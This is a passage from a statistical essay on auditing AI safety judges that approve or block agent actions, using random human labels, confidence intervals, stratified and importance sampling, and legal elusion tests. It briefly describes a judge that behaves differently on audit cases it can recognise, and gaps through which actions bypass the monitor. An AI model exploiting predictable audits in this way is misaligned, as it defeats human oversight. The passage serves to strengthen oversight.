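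Kappa is unreliable in a random sample of 100 actions, because a human would block only about three of them. Roughly one sample in ten has at least one action that both the judge and the human would block and no disagreements, which gives a kappa of exactly 1. More than one in five has no action that both would block. Kappa is then zero or negative, or undefined if neither blocked anything.

The bootstrap is a common alternative to the formula. The auditor draws 100 cases with replacement from the 100 labelled ones and computes kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values serves as the interval. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses models to classify research papers on AI safety, calculates its intervals from 2,000 such resamples. Resampling can't supply cases the sample lacks, so if the 100 labels contain no disagreement, no resample will either, and the interval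 shrinks to the single point 1. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many kinds of interval in simulations and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items.

A small sample can establish very little about kappa. On the question where Zec and colleagues' evaluators had a kappa of 0.04, the 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values. For panels of three or more raters, Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the standard error popular statistics packages report for Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, is not valid for constructing confidence intervals.

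Switching to J doesn't help with any of this. Its sensitivity term is estimated from the same three or so blocked actions, so J has a standard error of about 0.29, the same as kappa's.

### Why high agreement doesn't make a judge a substitute

Researchers often check a judge against a small set of human labels, report a high agreement figure, and then analyse thousands of the judge's scores as if people had given them. How far agreement can justify this depends partly on the measure. A judge that scores every answer too low by the same amount can correlate perfectly with people while never giving the score they would. (Correlation is more useful for working out how many human labels a judge can save.)

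Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested this on a large scale at Nvidia. Three experts and 54 models scored the same 1,994 answers to questions by comparing each with a reference answer. The experts could give 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first step, 36 models passed by having a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The second step used kappa. The experts' kappas with one another averaged 0.80, and a model passed if its average kappa with the experts was no more than one standard deviation below that. Only 27 models passed both steps, so nine correlated strongly with the experts but didn't agree with them closely enough.

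The second step is imprecise because three experts make only three pairs, and a standard deviation computed from three numbers is very uncertain. Another problem is that Mixtral 8x22B, the top-ranked judge with a kappa of 0.81, had also written some of the answers. A kappa computed over all the answers together doesn't show whether the model scored its own more generously, and adding more experts wouldn't fix that.

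Such favouritism can make a comparison misleading. Suppose an operator wants to know which of two agents is safer. Each takes 100,000 actions, and a human would block exactly 3% of both agents' actions. On the first agent, the judge performs as in the invented month. The second agent writes longer commands, and the judge wrongly blocks 1,000 of its harmless actions instead of 500. The judge blocks 2% of the first agent's actions and 2.5% of the second's. With this many verdicts, the gap is more than seven standard errors wide, so an operator who relied on a statistical test would wrongly conclude that the second agent is more dangerous.

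The operator would get little warning from the agreement figures. Agreement is 98% for the first agent and 97.5% for the second, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.53. With 400 human labels per agent, the difference between the two agreement rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the audit would probably miss the difference. With 1,000 verdicts per agent, the gap would usually look like chance, but more verdicts would make the false conclusion look more certain.

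The comparison goes wrong because the judge's error rates differ between the two agents. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both, it would shrink a real difference by the factor J but could not create a false one. Similarly, on a rating scale, a judge that is half a point too strict with everyone leaves the difference between two groups unchanged. Agreement measures mostly reflect how far the judge's scores scatter around the human ones, and a small bias against one group adds very little to that scatter.

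Arawjo used simulations to measure how often judges' errors lead to false positives, as part of work on evalstats, a software package released in September 2026. He generated groups with no true difference between them, simulated judges with various biases and amounts of noise, and ran standard tests on the judges' raw scores. A test at the usual 5% significance level should find a false difference 5% of the time. On five-point rating scales, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

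When the judge's scores contain a lot of random error, a small bias towards one group is hard to detect. Reducing that error raises agreement and also makes a test more likely to find the bias statistically significant. Only nearly perfect agreement rules out an appreciable bias.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but in one setting there were still about 37% false positives at a kappa of 0.81. Raw agreement and AC1 were no safer, since the same value of either could occur with almost no risk or with near-certain error. How often this happens in practice depends on how often real judges favour one group, which a simulation can't determine.

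Arawjo also found a case with real judges, using 860 essays on four topics by American students who were learning English. Trained raters had scored the topics almost equally, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.47). Arawjo had six language models score the same essays and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, this average and the raters' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement. But a standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models scored essays on being busy too high and those on distance learning slightly too low. Arawjo had picked these topics because the raters scored them so similarly, so the case shows that careful researchers can be misled in this way, but not how often.

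Bias can also hide a real difference. In a constructed example, Arawjo compared two versions of an AI system that wrote feedback for people practising job interviews. The new version was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it wrote shorter text and the judge rewarded length. The judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one, even though the judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83. Arawjo advises using the human labels to correct the judge's scores, by prediction-powered inference, however high the agreement is. When he did this with the 120 labelled essays, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

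## Why a random sample of human labels supports a guarantee

Arawjo could correct the judges' scores with only 120 labelled essays because he drew them at random. Labels on cases chosen in an unknown way establish almost nothing about the rest, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how little. Suppose an auditor in the invented month has 400 labels with eight disagreements, and doesn't know how the 400 actions were chosen. The judge and the human might agree on all of the other 99,600 actions or on none of them, so the disagreement rate could be anything from 0.008% to 99.6%. If the 400 actions were drawn at random, the same eight disagreements give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%.

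### The argument from an unpredictable draw

Christiano's argument for random labelling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The draw can pick any case for labelling.
2. The draw takes place after the judge has given its verdict.
3. The judge cannot predict the draw.
4. Labelled and unlabelled cases therefore cannot differ systematically, and the judge's record on the labelled ones is evidence about all of them.

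Let *dᵢ* be 1 if the human label on case *i* would differ from the verdict, and 0 if it would match. The verdicts are recorded before the sample is drawn, so every *dᵢ* is fixed, though still unknown, and only the draw is random. If every case has the same chance of selection, the sample average of *dᵢ* will, over many draws, average out to the disagreement rate. The average from a single draw can differ from that rate by chance, and the confidence interval allows for this.

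The guarantee does not require an accurate judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate agents with three judges and no human labels, but recommends random human audits as the default for anyone who can afford them, because the audits' validity depends only on a procedure the evaluator controls. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations where all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases, and the method's statistical guarantee still held. Bad judges affect how many human labels such a method needs, but not whether its intervals are valid.

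### How an audit can break the argument

The guarantee assumes that the draw can pick any case, which isn't true of an audit that covers only flagged cases. In the invented month, auditing only the actions the judge blocked would leave out every action it should have blocked but didn't, and would put the disagreement rate at 25% instead of 2%. Statisticians call this verification bias. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks that used a model to select papers, avoided this bias by auditing random samples of the papers the model had kept and of three pools of papers it had not kept.

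User complaints make an even poorer audit, because nobody knows how likely a given mistake is to lead to one. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. At Pinterest, the prevalence estimated from random samples correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Suppose that in the invented month users complain about 20% of the wrong blocks, which interrupt their work, and about 2% of the missed actions, which few users notice. The operator would receive 100 complaints about wrong blocks and 30 about missed actions, although missed actions are three times as common.

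The draw also has to be unpredictable. If auditors always check the first action of each hour, or if audited actions carry a mark that the judge can read, the judge may behave differently on them. In the extreme case, it would match the human on all 400 audited actions while the true disagreement rate stayed at 2%. Christiano describes one way this could happen in *Handling adversarial errors*. Training might produce a model that does well only because that is how it survives selection, and that behaves differently once the selection pressure is gone. He calls the scenario outlandish. Making the draw only after the verdict is on file is an easy precaution, since until then there is nothing for the judge to recognise. Christiano doubts that anyone will need cryptographic-grade randomness for the draw.

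### Labellers who see the verdict first

A random draw doesn't help if the judge influences the labels. Wei Dai's condition in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* rules out this influence. The usual safeguard is blind labelling, in which the labeller doesn't see the judge's verdict.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how human labels change when the labellers see a model's suggestions. The researchers hired 410 crowd workers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers compared these tags with GPT-4's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missing and extra tags. When the workers hadn't seen GPT-4's tags, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47.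 When other workers saw the tags as suggestions they could accept or reject, it was 0.79, although GPT-4's tags were the same. The score of a second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The number of quotes tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save the workers time, but the workers were more confident in their answers as a result of seeing them.

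Tagging themes is subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a much smaller effect. Two annotators first corrected a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts, and later labelled texts without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the model's labels.

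With two annotators and so few texts, that comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even a small effect can seriously distort an audit when disagreements are rare. Suppose labellers who see the verdict adopt it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In the invented month, measured agreement would rise from 98% to 99%, halving the measured disagreement rate. This kind of error always makes the judge look better, unlike random labelling mistakes, which usually make a good judge look worse.

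Blind labelling can show that model judges agree with humans less than humans agree with each other. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests language models for bias in international conflicts, two students scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The students agreed well with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.75. Their kappa with the judges was lower by 0.25 for Claude and 0.42 for GLM-4.7, and both gaps were too large to be due to chance.

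### Cases that never get a label

Sometimes labellers skip a case or can't decide it. Suppose they return no decision on 20 of the 400 sampled actions and disagree with the judge on 6 of the other 380. Leaving out the undecided actions gives an estimated disagreement rate of 6/380, or 1.6%. But the rate for the full sample would be 1.5% if the human labels would have matched the judge's verdicts on all 20 undecided actions, and 6.5% if they would have differed on all of them. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to this range. The true rate may well be above 1.6%, since an action that confuses a person is more likely than most to confuse the judge.

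This problem also arises in forensic science, where researchers estimate examiners' error rates by giving them test items, some of which the examiners leave unanswered. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, earlier error rate estimates did not formally account for the missing answers, and only two studies had released enough information to calculate how many items went unanswered in each analysis.

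An auditor can pass undecided cases to a more senior labeller and report how many remain undecided. Replacing the undecided cases with fresh random ones would hide the problem, because the replacements that get a label would again be the easier ones.

### An average, not a worst case

An audit that meets all these conditions supports a claim about the average over many cases, but not about any particular case. Christiano raises this reservation in *Handling adversarial errors*. If a system gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, "one" mistake for the learner is, on average, 99 uncorrected bad decisions followed by a corrected one. Christiano considers this the biggest reason to label a substantial share of decisions.

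At the invented month's audit probability of 0.4%, an average of 249 decisions go uncorrected before an audit picks one. If the judge has misunderstood one type of command, it could approve that command 173 times with an even chance that no audit had picked any of those approvals. When the mistake does little harm, the operator can wait. But if one of the approved actions deletes a customer database, there is only a 0.4% chance that the audit will include it, and the label would probably arrive after the damage. The month's disagreement rate is 2% whether or not the 1,500 missed actions include the deletion.

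Averages are enough in situations that Christiano later called low-stakes. In *low stakes alignment*, he defines these as situations where we care very little about any small number of decisions. Many agent actions are low-stakes in this sense, but deleting a database is not. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same point about training: a model trained for good average performance may be generally safe but still, on rare occasions, suggest something catastrophic. Christiano adds that low stakes don't guarantee safety either, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Labels from people who don't understand those steps would not reveal the decline.

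### Exact and Wilson intervals

The simple interval excludes the true rate too often when disagreements are few, because a sample that happens to contain too few of them makes both the estimate and its standard error too small. Two other methods avoid this problem.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible count. For eight disagreements in 400 labels, its upper end is the rate *p* at which a sample would contain eight or fewer disagreements only 2.5% of the time:

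Σ (from *k* = 0 to 8) C(400, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 400. A computer solves this for *p* and gets 3.90%. The lower end is the rate at which a sample would contain eight or more disagreements only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.87%.

The Wilson interval keeps the idea of 1.96 standard errors but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the sample. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the sample share *p̂*. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

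[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p̂* = 0.02 and *n* = 400, this gives 1.02% to 3.90%.

| Method | 3 disagreements in 400 | 8 disagreements in 400 | Samples whose interval misses a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.1% to 1.6% | 0.6% to 3.4% | 10.5% |
| Wilson | 0.3% to 2.2% | 1.0% to 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Exact | 0.2% to 2.2% | 0.9% to 3.9% | 2.9% |

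All three intervals are supposed to miss the true disagreement rate in 5% of samples. The simple interval misses twice as often, mostly because it ends below the true rate and makes the judge look better than it is. The exact interval never misses more than 5% of the time, whatever the true rate, but is usually a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval misses close to 5% of the time on average but can do worse at particular rates. If the true rate were 0.04%, it would miss in about 15% of samples, because a single disagreement would put its lower end above the true rate. An auditor who has promised a guarantee should therefore use the exact interval, while the Wilson interval is good enough for a monthly chart.

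### When some cases are more likely to be audited

An auditor can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others, for example to get more labels on suspicious actions. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection, the auditor knows that chance, and the calculation corrects for it.

The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. If case *i* has audit probability *πᵢ* and there are *N* cases in all, the estimated disagreement rate is

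(1/*N*) × the sum of *dᵢ* / *πᵢ* over the audited cases.

A case with a 5% chance of being audited appears in about one sample in twenty. It counts as twenty cases when it appears, so it counts once on average.

In the invented month, suppose the auditor draws 100 of the 2,000 blocked actions and 300 of the 98,000 allowed ones. The sample would typically contain 25 disagreements among the blocked actions and 5 among the allowed ones, an unweighted rate of 30 out of 400, or 7.5%. With weights, each blocked action counts as 20 and each allowed action as about 327, so the estimated number of disagreements is 25 × 20 + 5 × 327, or about 2,130, and the rate is 2.1%. The standard error is 0.7 points, the same as for an ordinary random sample, and each missed action in the sample now moves the estimate by a third of a point.

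Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, so every item needs some chance. Dobi and colleagues sample each item at Pinterest in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, and they add a small constant to the score to keep every item's chance above zero. New items without a score get the day's median. The risk score doesn't have to be accurate. When the researchers made it less accurate in simulations, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but the intervals became 27% wider with a moderately degraded score and 63% wider with a badly degraded one. Pinterest also draws its human checks from this weighted sample, because the judge's error rate may differ on risky or widely seen items.

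The auditor has to record the selection probabilities when drawing the sample. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* recorded them but reported only the raw counts for each pool, and noted that estimates for all the papers would require the weights.

### Sorting cases into strata

Instead of giving each case its own probability, the auditor can sort the cases into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. If stratum *j* contains a share *Wⱼ* of all cases and the sample from it has a disagreement rate of *p̂ⱼ*, the stratified estimate is

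*W*₁*p̂*₁ + *W*₂*p̂*₂ + … + *W*ₖ*p̂*ₖ.

Stratified sampling is inverse-probability weighting with the same audit probability for every case in a stratum. It can be more precise than an ordinary random sample because the number of labels from each stratum is fixed. The gain is largest when cases within a stratum are alike and the strata differ from one another.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 80.54% of which were correct. They sorted the answers into strata by how confident GPT-5.5 had said it was in each one. They then simulated 5,000 audits, revealing the correct answers to 200 questions in each. When every stratum received the same number of labels, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When each stratum received labels in proportion to its size, the typical error fell to 2.46 points. The best possible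 allocation, which an auditor could work out only by knowing all the answers in advance, had a typical error of 2.41 points.

Most of that improvement comes from avoiding the equal split's poor allocation of labels. GPT-5.5's stated confidence was very unevenly distributed, so an equal split put many labels in nearly empty strata and too few in the strata with most of the answers. An ordinary random sample of 200 questions would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and matching the proportional design with random sampling would take about 250 labels. Stratifying therefore saved about 50 labels, which is useful but a much smaller gain than the drop from 4.56 to 2.46 suggests.

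The method works even if the model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. On a second benchmark, with questions about images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 points. Overconfidence doesn't bias the estimate, because the confidence figures only determine which stratum an answer goes into, and the accuracy of each stratum is estimated from the human labels. If the figures were pure noise, every stratum would have about the same accuracy, and the proportional design would do about as well as an ordinary random sample.

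*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) checks a tool that removes signs of race from police reports, so that Californian prosecutors can make a first charging decision without seeing those signs. GPT-5.5 looked for details the tool had missed. Because GPT-5.5 and the tool might miss the same details, the researchers corrected for GPT-5.5's errors with human labels on a small stratified random sample. With this correction, they estimated that 3.3% of the reports' narratives still contained something the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove.

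An auditor can also label a small pilot sample from each stratum, then send more of the remaining labels to the strata where the results vary most. Pooling the two rounds into one average could bias the estimate, because the pilot results determined the size of the second round. Choi and colleagues instead use the pilot results only for the pilot cases and estimate the rest of the stratum from the second round. If a stratum has *N* cases, the overseer and humans disagreed on *x* of the *m* pilot cases, and the second round has a disagreement rate of *q*, the estimated disagreement rate for the stratum is (*x* + (*N* − *m*)*q*) / *N*.

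In the invented month, sorting the actions by verdict would help only a little. With 400 labels, a proportional split (8 blocked actions and 392 allowed ones) lowers the standard error from 0.70 to 0.68 points, and the best split (27 and 373) lowers it to 0.64. Three-quarters of the disagreements are among the 98,000 allowed actions, and sorting by verdict does not separate them from the other allowed actions.

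## Bounding disagreements that are rare

Sorting by verdict leaves the 1,500 missed actions scattered among the 98,000 that the judge allowed. With a better judge or fewer human labels, a random sample might contain no missed actions. The simple formula would then give an estimated rate of zero with a standard error of zero, even though the estimate is still uncertain. Such a sample rules out high error rates, but the judge may still make some errors.

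### What a clean sample rules out

If the true disagreement rate is *p*, a random human label matches the verdict with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* labels all match with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, 400 labels would all match only about three times in 10,000, so an auditor who sees 400 matches can dismiss that rate. At 0.2%, they would all match 45% of the time, so the auditor can't dismiss it. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up 5% of the time:

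(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 400 clean labels the limit is 0.75%. (The exact interval would end at 0.92%, because it keeps half of its 5% risk of error for a lower end, which a clean sample doesn't need.)

A sample with one or two disagreements still gives an upper limit, but a higher one. With 400 labels, the limit rises from 0.75% with no disagreements to 1.18% with one and 1.57% with two. The table shows how many labels the auditor needs to lower the limit to a given rate.

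| Upper limit on the rate | Labels if none disagree | If one disagrees | If two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

At 400 labels a month, showing that the disagreement rate is below 0.1% takes seven and a half months with no disagreements, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes more than 60 years with none.

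The table describes a judge's long-run disagreement rate over an endless stream of cases. In a month with 100,000 actions, a rate of 0.001% is a single action. The auditor would have to label 95,000 randomly chosen actions to have a 95% chance of including that one, so random sampling is too expensive a way to rule out a single disaster.

A good judge can easily fail a test that allows no disagreements. Suppose the operator requires 299 labels with no disagreements to show that the disagreement rate is below 1%. A judge with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 0.075%. A larger test that allows some disagreements passes good judges more often. With 628 labels and up to two disagreements allowed, the judge with a true rate of 0.5% passes 39% of the time, and the chance of passing a judge with a true rate of 1% is still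 5%.

The operator has to choose the test before seeing the labels. If an operator can discard a sample of 299 labels that contains a disagreement and try once more, a judge that disagrees with humans 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Auditors who check the results as they arrive need wider confidence limits.

### Wrong blocks are cheap to count and misses are not

Of the judge's 2,000 disagreements with the human, 500 are wrong blocks among 2,000 blocked actions (25%) and 1,500 are misses among 98,000 allowed actions (1.53%). Estimating the number of misses takes far more labels than estimating the number of wrong blocks.

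A random sample of 100 blocked actions would typically include 25 wrong blocks, which scales up to an estimate of 500 for the month, with a standard error of about 85. A random sample of 100 allowed actions would typically include one or two misses, and about one sample in five would include none. Each miss in the sample represents 980 in the month, so the standard error is about 1,200, almost as large as the true number of misses. Reducing it to 85 would take about 17,000 labels.

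A low miss rate can still mean many misses when a judge allows many actions. Suppose another judge also made 1,500 correct blocks, and a random sample of 400 of the 98,000 actions it allowed contained no misses. The auditor could say that at most 0.75% of the allowed actions were misses. But 0.75% of 98,000 is 735 actions, so this judge might still miss about a third of everything a human would block.

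### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. In American lawsuits, each side must search its files and hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. There are often too many files to read, so lawyers use search terms or a model trained on reviewers' decisions (technology-assisted review). Most documents end up in a discard pile, or null set, that otherwise goes unread. In an elusion test, the lawyers read a random sample from that pile to check how many relevant documents the search missed.

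*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, and recall, also called sensitivity, as the share of relevant documents that the review found. In the invented month, elusion is 1,500 out of 98,000, or 1.53%, and recall is 50%.

Elusion tests are popular when relevant documents are rare. According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection takes too much work in such cases, and elusion is easier to estimate and interpret. But a low elusion rate is least informative in these collections. If 1% of the documents are relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%.

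For a time, much of the profession used a sample of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation on the number 2399" and traces it to the sample size that estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is the worst case, for a rate near 50%. At low rates the same sample is much more precise, and if none of the 2,399 documents is relevant, the upper limit is about 0.12%. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, guidelines from 2023, recommends checking a set of search terms with 400 documents from the pile the terms selected and 6,000 from the pile they excluded. It also warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, no manageable sample may be large enough.

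A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL produced a well-documented test, which the court's special master, Favro, described in a July 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from its discard pile and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which brought up 28 documents, all of them relevant. Favro applied the 0.08% rate to the whole discard pile, which by then held 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 of them were relevant.

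Favro doubted the elusion test because its sample had contained none of the 28 relevant documents found by the extra search. But the sample covered only about 0.4% of the pile, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if Deal Genius had done everything correctly. Finding 28 is also consistent with the test's estimate of 530 relevant documents, especially since the exact interval for two in 2,397 runs from about 70 to 2,000 documents. A random sample gives a rough estimate of how many relevant documents are left, but it doesn't show where they are. A targeted search can find them, and Favro was right to order Deal Genius to review the results of a further search term.

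Favro's other concern was better founded. Deal Genius had exported two entire mailboxes, including years of email that the court had not asked for. The extra email lowers the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed. The ruling mentions 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which the parties might stop searching. The judge in the invented month would meet that threshold while missing half of what a human would block.

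Elusion tests are also weak because they cover only the documents nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented review of five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never saw the other four million. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unseen documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the two reviewed piles show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really were, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were in fact relevant. Recall is therefore 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

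Real reviews show the same effect, which matters because the article's author chose the numbers and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied document reviews from Irish litigation. ACEDS lists five comparisons from the study in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points, in one case giving 91% instead of 55%. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron) describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a 24-person team used an active-learning tool on 45,004 documents. The elusion test found no relevant documents in the discard pile, giving a recall of 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. The 64% figure rests on 73 relevant documents and is uncertain by about 11 points either way, which is far too little to explain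 the gap. The elusion test missed relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, because those documents were no longer in the pile it sampled.

In April 2025, a judge in litigation over insulin prices told Express Scripts to sample from its full set of documents, including those that had been through quality control, which the company had wanted to leave out, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The judge accepted the company's aim of at least 70% recall but did not make it binding. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that the federal courts have still not set a general standard for a successful search.

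An audit of agent actions can leave out cases in the same way. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without consulting the judge, and users can add rules that allow further actions. A sample of the judge's "allow" verdicts would include none of these actions. To estimate how many harmful actions get through the whole system, the auditor also has to sample the actions that bypass the judge.

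Sampling from one pile also reveals the overseer's verdict to the labellers. ACEDS lists this among the possible causes of inflated recall, because people who know that every document came from a rejected pile may be inclined to reject them too. An auditor can prevent this by mixing blocked and allowed actions in the labellers' queue.

### Putting the labels where the mistakes are

An auditor who can guess where the misses are needs fewer labels to estimate how many there are. Suppose a second model gives every allowed action a risk score, and the 5,000 highest-scoring actions contain 1,200 of the 1,500 misses. The miss rate is then 24% in this group and 0.32% among the other 93,000 actions.

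Neyman allocation divides the labels between the groups in the way that makes the estimate most precise. Each group receives labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of a single label in it, √( *p*(1 − *p*) ). This product is 5,000 × 0.427 = 2,135 for the risky group and 93,000 × 0.0567 = 5,273 for the rest, so out of 400 labels, about 115 go to the risky group and 285 to the rest. The standard error of the miss rate is then 0.38 points, compared with 0.61 for 400 random labels from the allowed pile. Without the risk score, the same precision would take about 1,050 labels.

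The calculation uses the miss rates in both groups, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand, but a rough guess works nearly as well here. An even split of 200 and 200 gives a standard error of 0.41 points. (Choi and colleagues' even split did badly because it put many labels in strata that were almost empty.) Dividing the labels in proportion to group size, with 20 for the risky group and 380 for the rest, gives 0.56 points and loses most of the precision that the score could add.

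The 285 labels from the larger group will include one miss on average, and 40% of the time they will include none. If they include none, the auditor would estimate about 1,200 misses in total, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.20 points, about half the true value. But finding no misses in 285 labels only bounds the miss rate in that group below 1.05%, or about 970 actions. The true number in that group is 300, which the auditor can't distinguish from 0 or 900 with this sample.

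A better risk score wouldn't lower that limit, which depends only on how many labels come from the low-risk group. Oversampling the risky group raises the limit because it leaves fewer labels for the low-risk group. The auditor would also expect the low-risk group to contain any kind of mistake that neither the judge nor the scoring model detects. Lowering the limit for that group to 0.1% would take 2,995 clean labels from it.

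### Importance sampling

Instead of sorting actions into two groups, the auditor can let the audit probability rise smoothly with the risk score. This is importance sampling. If each draw picks case *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and *zᵢ* is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *zᵢ* / (*N* *qᵢ*) over the *n* draws.

The division corrects for items' unequal chances of being drawn, as in any weighted audit. Importance sampling adds a way to choose those chances. Ideally, auditors would draw only mistakes, all with the same probability, and the estimate would always be exactly right. This would require knowing every mistake in advance, so auditors instead use a score that they hope rises with the risk of a mistake.

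Sampling by a bad score can give a worse estimate than sampling at random. With 400 random labels from the 98,000 allowed actions, each label represents 245 actions. Suppose the score gives one of the missed actions only a tenth of the average chance of selection. If the sample includes that action, it counts as 2,450 missed actions, more than there are in the month. The estimate is still right on average, but it is usually a little too low and occasionally far too high.

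Stratified importance sampling limits this risk by dividing the cases into groups, giving each group a fixed number of labels, and using the score only within groups. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested it on six datasets with known correct answers. They simulated hundreds of audits with each method and compared the mean squared error with that of ordinary random sampling. The table gives some of their results. A value of 2 means that the method did as well as random sampling with twice as many labels.

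| Model under audit | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary classifier | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

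The first row is the closest to an audit of a good judge. A random sample of 500 would contain about two errors, and the estimated error rate of 0.44% would have a standard error of 0.30 percentage points. The combined method cuts the standard error to about 0.12 points, which would otherwise take about 3,160 random labels. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but importance sampling with strata did better.

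The combination isn't always better. On a second set of handwritten digits, importance sampling alone scored 3.44 with 80 labels, while the combination scored only 2.20. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove conditions under which the combination is better, but these depend on where the errors are, so an auditor can't check them beforehand. They also tried many ways of grouping and scoring and reported a selection in their main results. An auditor has to choose one without knowing the answers and may see a smaller gain.

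An adaptive method uses the first labels to improve the probabilities for later ones, which suits an auditor who starts with no known mistakes. In the same tests, adaptive importance sampling did best on MNIST, with a value of 10.31 at 100 labels and 12.82 at 1,400. On the breast cancer data, with only 50 labels, it reached 1.22 and did worse than the combined method. The adaptive method also needs labels in several rounds, whereas Marsigli and Lopez de Haro designed theirs for teams that send out a single batch.

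### A miss rate from 52 actions

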